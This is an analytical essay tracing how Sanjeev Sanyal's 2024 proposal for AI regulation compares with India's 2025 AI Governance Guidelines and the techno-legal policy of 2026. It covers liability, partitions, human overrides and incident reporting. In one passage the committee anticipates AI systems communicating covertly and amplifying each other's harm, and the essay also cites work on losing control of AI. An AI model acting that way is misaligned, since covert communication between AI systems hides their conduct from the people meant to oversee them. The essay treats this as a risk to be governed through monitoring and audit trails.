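The government began work on national AI guidelines before Sanyal and his co-authors released their paper. The government's Principal Scientific Adviser chaired an advisory group on a regulatory framework for India, and a subcommittee under that group wrote the first draft of the guidelines. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, MeitY formed the subcommittee on 9 November 2023. Sanyal and Dudani had published their Hindustan Times article two days earlier. The timing is probably a coincidence, because a ministry is unlikely to set up a committee that quickly in response to an opinion article.

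Balaraman Ravindran, an AI professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, headed the subcommittee, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). He is also one of the nine people Sanyal and colleagues thank for their help.

### The January 2025 draft

MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025. The subcommittee wanted ministries and regulators to share the work of governing AI under a permanent coordination committee, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. Mishra's *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation* reported in March 2024 that a committee with members from several ministries had already recommended an inter-ministerial body in February. So within weeks of the paper's release, some officials were proposing coordination between ministries, while Sanyal wanted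 a specialist regulator.

Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, found at least three regulatory strategies in the draft. One relied on broad principles, and another was a "techno-legal" approach that builds legal requirements into the design of technology. The third was a choice between licensing companies and regulating their activities by the sector in which they use AI, and the subcommittee preferred to start with activities. Sridhar doubted that these strategies fit together and warned that the draft's reliance on voluntary commitments could weaken all of them.

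The draft had a few points in common with the paper. The subcommittee wanted a technical secretariat to develop a "systems-level understanding" of AI and keep a database of incidents. It also suggested using technology to trace who is responsible for what, as Sanyal and his colleagues had. But officials can study an industry as a system without believing that its future is unpredictable. Sridhar traces the draft's principles to the OECD and to Indian industry bodies. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* also describes the recommendations as drawing largely on the OECD's 2019 principles.

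The public consultation closed on 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, and drew more than 2,500 submissions. Some conflicted with Sanyal's view that AI needs a new theory of regulation. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), for instance, argues that AI is advanced machine learning, which people have used for 30 years.

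### The 2025 Guidelines compared with the paper

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee of 11, again under Ravindran, to review the submissions and write the final version, which MeitY released on 5 November. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. It recommends relying on existing laws and regulators and asking companies to adopt voluntary safeguards, some of which could become compulsory as the industry matures.

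| Subject | The 2024 paper | The 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mostly compulsory rules | Mostly voluntary measures |
| Risk classes | Opposed, though not consistently | An India-specific risk classification |
| Guardrails | Technical thresholds for each system | Monitoring to keep systems within bounds, especially in critical sectors |
| Partitions | For every system, whatever its risk | None |
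| Human control | Overrides, and joint approval of high-risk actions | Human review at critical points, and circuit breakers where people are too slow |
| Transparency | Compulsory factsheets and audits | Transparency reports, self-certification and audits, mostly voluntary |
| Liability | Set in advance for developers, operators and users | Graded by function, risk and due diligence |
| Incident reports | Compulsory | Encouraged, without the threat of penalties |
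| Institutions | A specialist regulator | A coordinating group, with enforcement by existing regulators |
| Registry of algorithms | National | None |

Ravindran and colleagues come closest to the paper on human control. They write that AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict", a view similar to the paper's. They want people to be able to review or override AI outputs at critical decision points. For high-speed algorithmic trading, where a person cannot react in time, they suggest circuit breakers and other automatic limits.

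The committee mentions trading only as an example of a field where human oversight does not work, whereas Sanyal uses it as a model for regulating all AI. The committee also distinguishes automatic halts from human overrides, which Sanyal and colleagues tend to conflate. Matthan, who sat on the committee, had objected in *CAS Regulations for AI* that people cannot keep up with fast machines. If the debate over the paper affected this passage at all, his objection may have influenced it more than the original proposal did.

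The incident database also resembles the paper's register of unforeseen events, since both are meant to feed lessons back into policy. However, the committee would use the reports to build a risk classification, which Sanyal opposes. It also hopes companies will report their own failures if they face no penalty, though a company may still prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

The disagreement over risk is smaller than it looks in the table. The committee wants to base its classification on evidence of actual harm in India and review its framework periodically, so its approach does not depend entirely on forecasts. Sanyal and colleagues also use risk levels in places. The two groups differ more on how to treat applications rated low-risk. For these, the committee would ask for only basic commitments, such as transparency reports and a way for users to complain, whereas Sanyal would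 still partition them.

Both groups accept that AI is unpredictable, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about liability. Sanyal and colleagues want to fix liability in advance, so that developers "will not be let off easily" for unintended consequences. Ravindran and colleagues accept that AI may cause harm despite reasonable precautions, and they would consider how much care a company took. They also note a Reserve Bank of India committee's advice to be tolerant of first-time or isolated errors in finance, but stress that the law still applies.

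The committee's clearest conflict with the paper is over connected systems. The committee wants to integrate AI with India's digital public infrastructure, including the Aadhaar identity system and the UPI payment network, and lists interoperability among the benefits. Sanyal worries about this kind of connection. The committee recognises that AI systems might communicate covertly and amplify one another's harm, but it proposes to address this through monitoring, audit trails and human control. Its category of "systemic risks" covers market concentration, geopolitical instability and regulatory change, but not faults that spread from one AI system to another.

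The committee proposes an AI Governance Group rather than a "SEBI for AI". The group would coordinate policy under the Principal Scientific Adviser, with technical advice from an expert committee and the AI Safety Institute. SEBI would have a seat in the group and continue to regulate securities markets. The suggested members do not include EAC-PM.

The committee allows for stricter rules later. Its short-term tasks include the risk classification and clear liability rules. In the medium term it wants common standards, a working incident database, and regulatory sandboxes, which Sanyal and colleagues also proposed. It leaves new laws for the long term, if new risks and capabilities require them.

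### Shared people and missing citations

At least three committee members knew the paper, so ignorance alone does not explain why the committee left out the paper's main proposals. Sanyal and colleagues had thanked Ravindran and Matthan, and Amlan Mohanty had cited the paper in the Carnegie India study he wrote with Shatakratu Sahu.

The members' familiarity with the paper does not show that it influenced them. Ravindran was acknowledged for helping with it, so ideas may have passed from him to Sanyal, and Ravindran was already leading the subcommittee when the paper came out. Matthan's column shows that people who are acknowledged do not necessarily agree with the paper. Experts on AI policy in Delhi, Chennai and Bengaluru often advise several official bodies, so some overlap between any two Indian documents on the subject is to be expected.

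None of the 51 reference notes in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* cites the paper. The committee was not especially selective about its sources, citing newspaper articles, blog posts and at least eight works by its own members, including a column by Matthan on techno-legal regulation. Ex Machina, which collects his columns, dates that one to 17 January 2024, a few weeks before his critique of Sanyal.

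The committee cites other works where it comes closest to the paper. For the sentence about AI's unpredictable evolution, it cites a July 2025 report from RAND, a US research organisation, on preparing for incidents in which people lose control of AI. For incident reporting, it cites work by Ravindran and by another member, Avinash Agarwal. It uses Mohanty and Sahu for its main risk categories.

The sources cited by the MeitY-appointed committee are enough to explain the similarities with the paper. The committee could still have used the paper's ideas without citing it, perhaps to avoid citing a government adviser who wanted a stricter policy than the ministry did.

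Some of the similarities may come from the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, an Indian system that uses consent tokens to control data sharing. NITI Aayog published that design in August 2020, more than three years before the paper, and the committee discusses it. Sanyal and colleagues suggest authentication tokens and testing models in "Confidential Clean Rooms", secure environments for computing with sensitive data.

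The seven principles at the start of the Guidelines come from the *FREE-AI Committee Report*, which the Reserve Bank of India published for the financial sector in August 2025. Most of them, such as fairness and accountability, are too general to trace to a particular author. "Innovation over Restraint" is more distinctive, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which Sanyal and colleagues criticise Britain for seeming to favour industrial growth at the expense of public welfare.

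In June 2025, SEBI also published a consultation paper on the use of AI in securities markets. This is weak evidence of Sanyal's influence, because SEBI already supervised trading algorithms and did not need his analogy to apply financial rules to AI used in finance.

An interest in complexity does not prove influence either. In *Assembly Theory*, Matthan came to the subject in 2025 through a theory that measures how many steps it takes to build an object. If the committee had recommended partitions, Sanyal's influence would have been likely even without a citation, because few other people had proposed them for every AI system.

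### Sanyal's campaign after the paper

Sanyal kept promoting the framework. In an interview, he called the EU's system "bound to fail" because it requires officials to judge in advance what is risky. He also repeated the paper's five proposals and its criticism of China. The Mainstream reported the interview in *Sanjeev Sanyal says AI Regulation System in the EU is bound to fail*, published after the EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024. His objection to the EU's system applies in part to the risk classification that MeitY's committee later recommended.

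Sanyal made a fuller case on a podcast in July 2025, the month MeitY appointed that committee. Business Today reported that he again called for an independent regulator modelled on SEBI. He pointed to the outages of 2024, when an update to a cloud service disrupted airports and cash machines, and argued that the failure of an AI system nobody understood would be worse. He also said foreign companies operating in India should have to explain how their AI works.

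Sanyal seemed to have narrowed his proposal for partitions. On the podcast he spoke of separating AI by sector, for example keeping financial AI apart from the AI that runs infrastructure. This would be easier to enforce because a bank could still connect its own systems, but it would not stop a fault from spreading within the banking sector.

On the same podcast, Sanyal complained that "AI regulation has been completely sidelined" while everyone was dazzled by large language models. He hoped the global AI summit India was due to host in 2026 would revive the debate. His complaint seems to be about the international discussion as well as India's, so it is not a direct criticism of MeitY. But 18 months after the paper, he was not claiming that the government had adopted his framework, and he was still promoting it in June 2026.

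### Policy in 2026

The government's next step, a white paper on techno-legal governance released by the Principal Scientific Adviser's office in January 2026, followed the Guidelines. Lokmat Times (2026) describes techno-legal governance as combining legal safeguards, technical controls and institutions. The 2024 paper had made a similar suggestion, to build some bans into algorithms, but only in one line, and the committee had already made the techno-legal approach central to the Guidelines.

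The white paper also kept the institutions the committee had proposed. NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) lists the coordinating group, the AI Safety Institute and the incident database, along with incentives for responsible companies. The Guidelines had made setting up the group a short-term priority, but in January the Principal Scientific Adviser's office still described it as a plan. The incident database would draw on a similar OECD project, according to Asia Insurance Post, and companies would regulate themselves partly by publishing transparency reports and testing their systems for weaknesses.

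India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February. In a note that month, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, emphasised wide access to AI, Indian-built technology and "innovation over restraint". Sanyal had hoped instead for a debate about catastrophic failures. The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead* was more critical of the government and pointed to gaps in public consultation, regulation and infrastructure.

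Renewed talk of an AI law from the middle of the year brought the government closer to Sanyal's view that voluntary measures are not enough. But Vaishnaw's stated reason for a new law, that the IT law is outdated, does not depend on Sanyal's theory. A new law could give Sanyal the binding rules he wants, but it could also make the risk classes he opposes compulsory.
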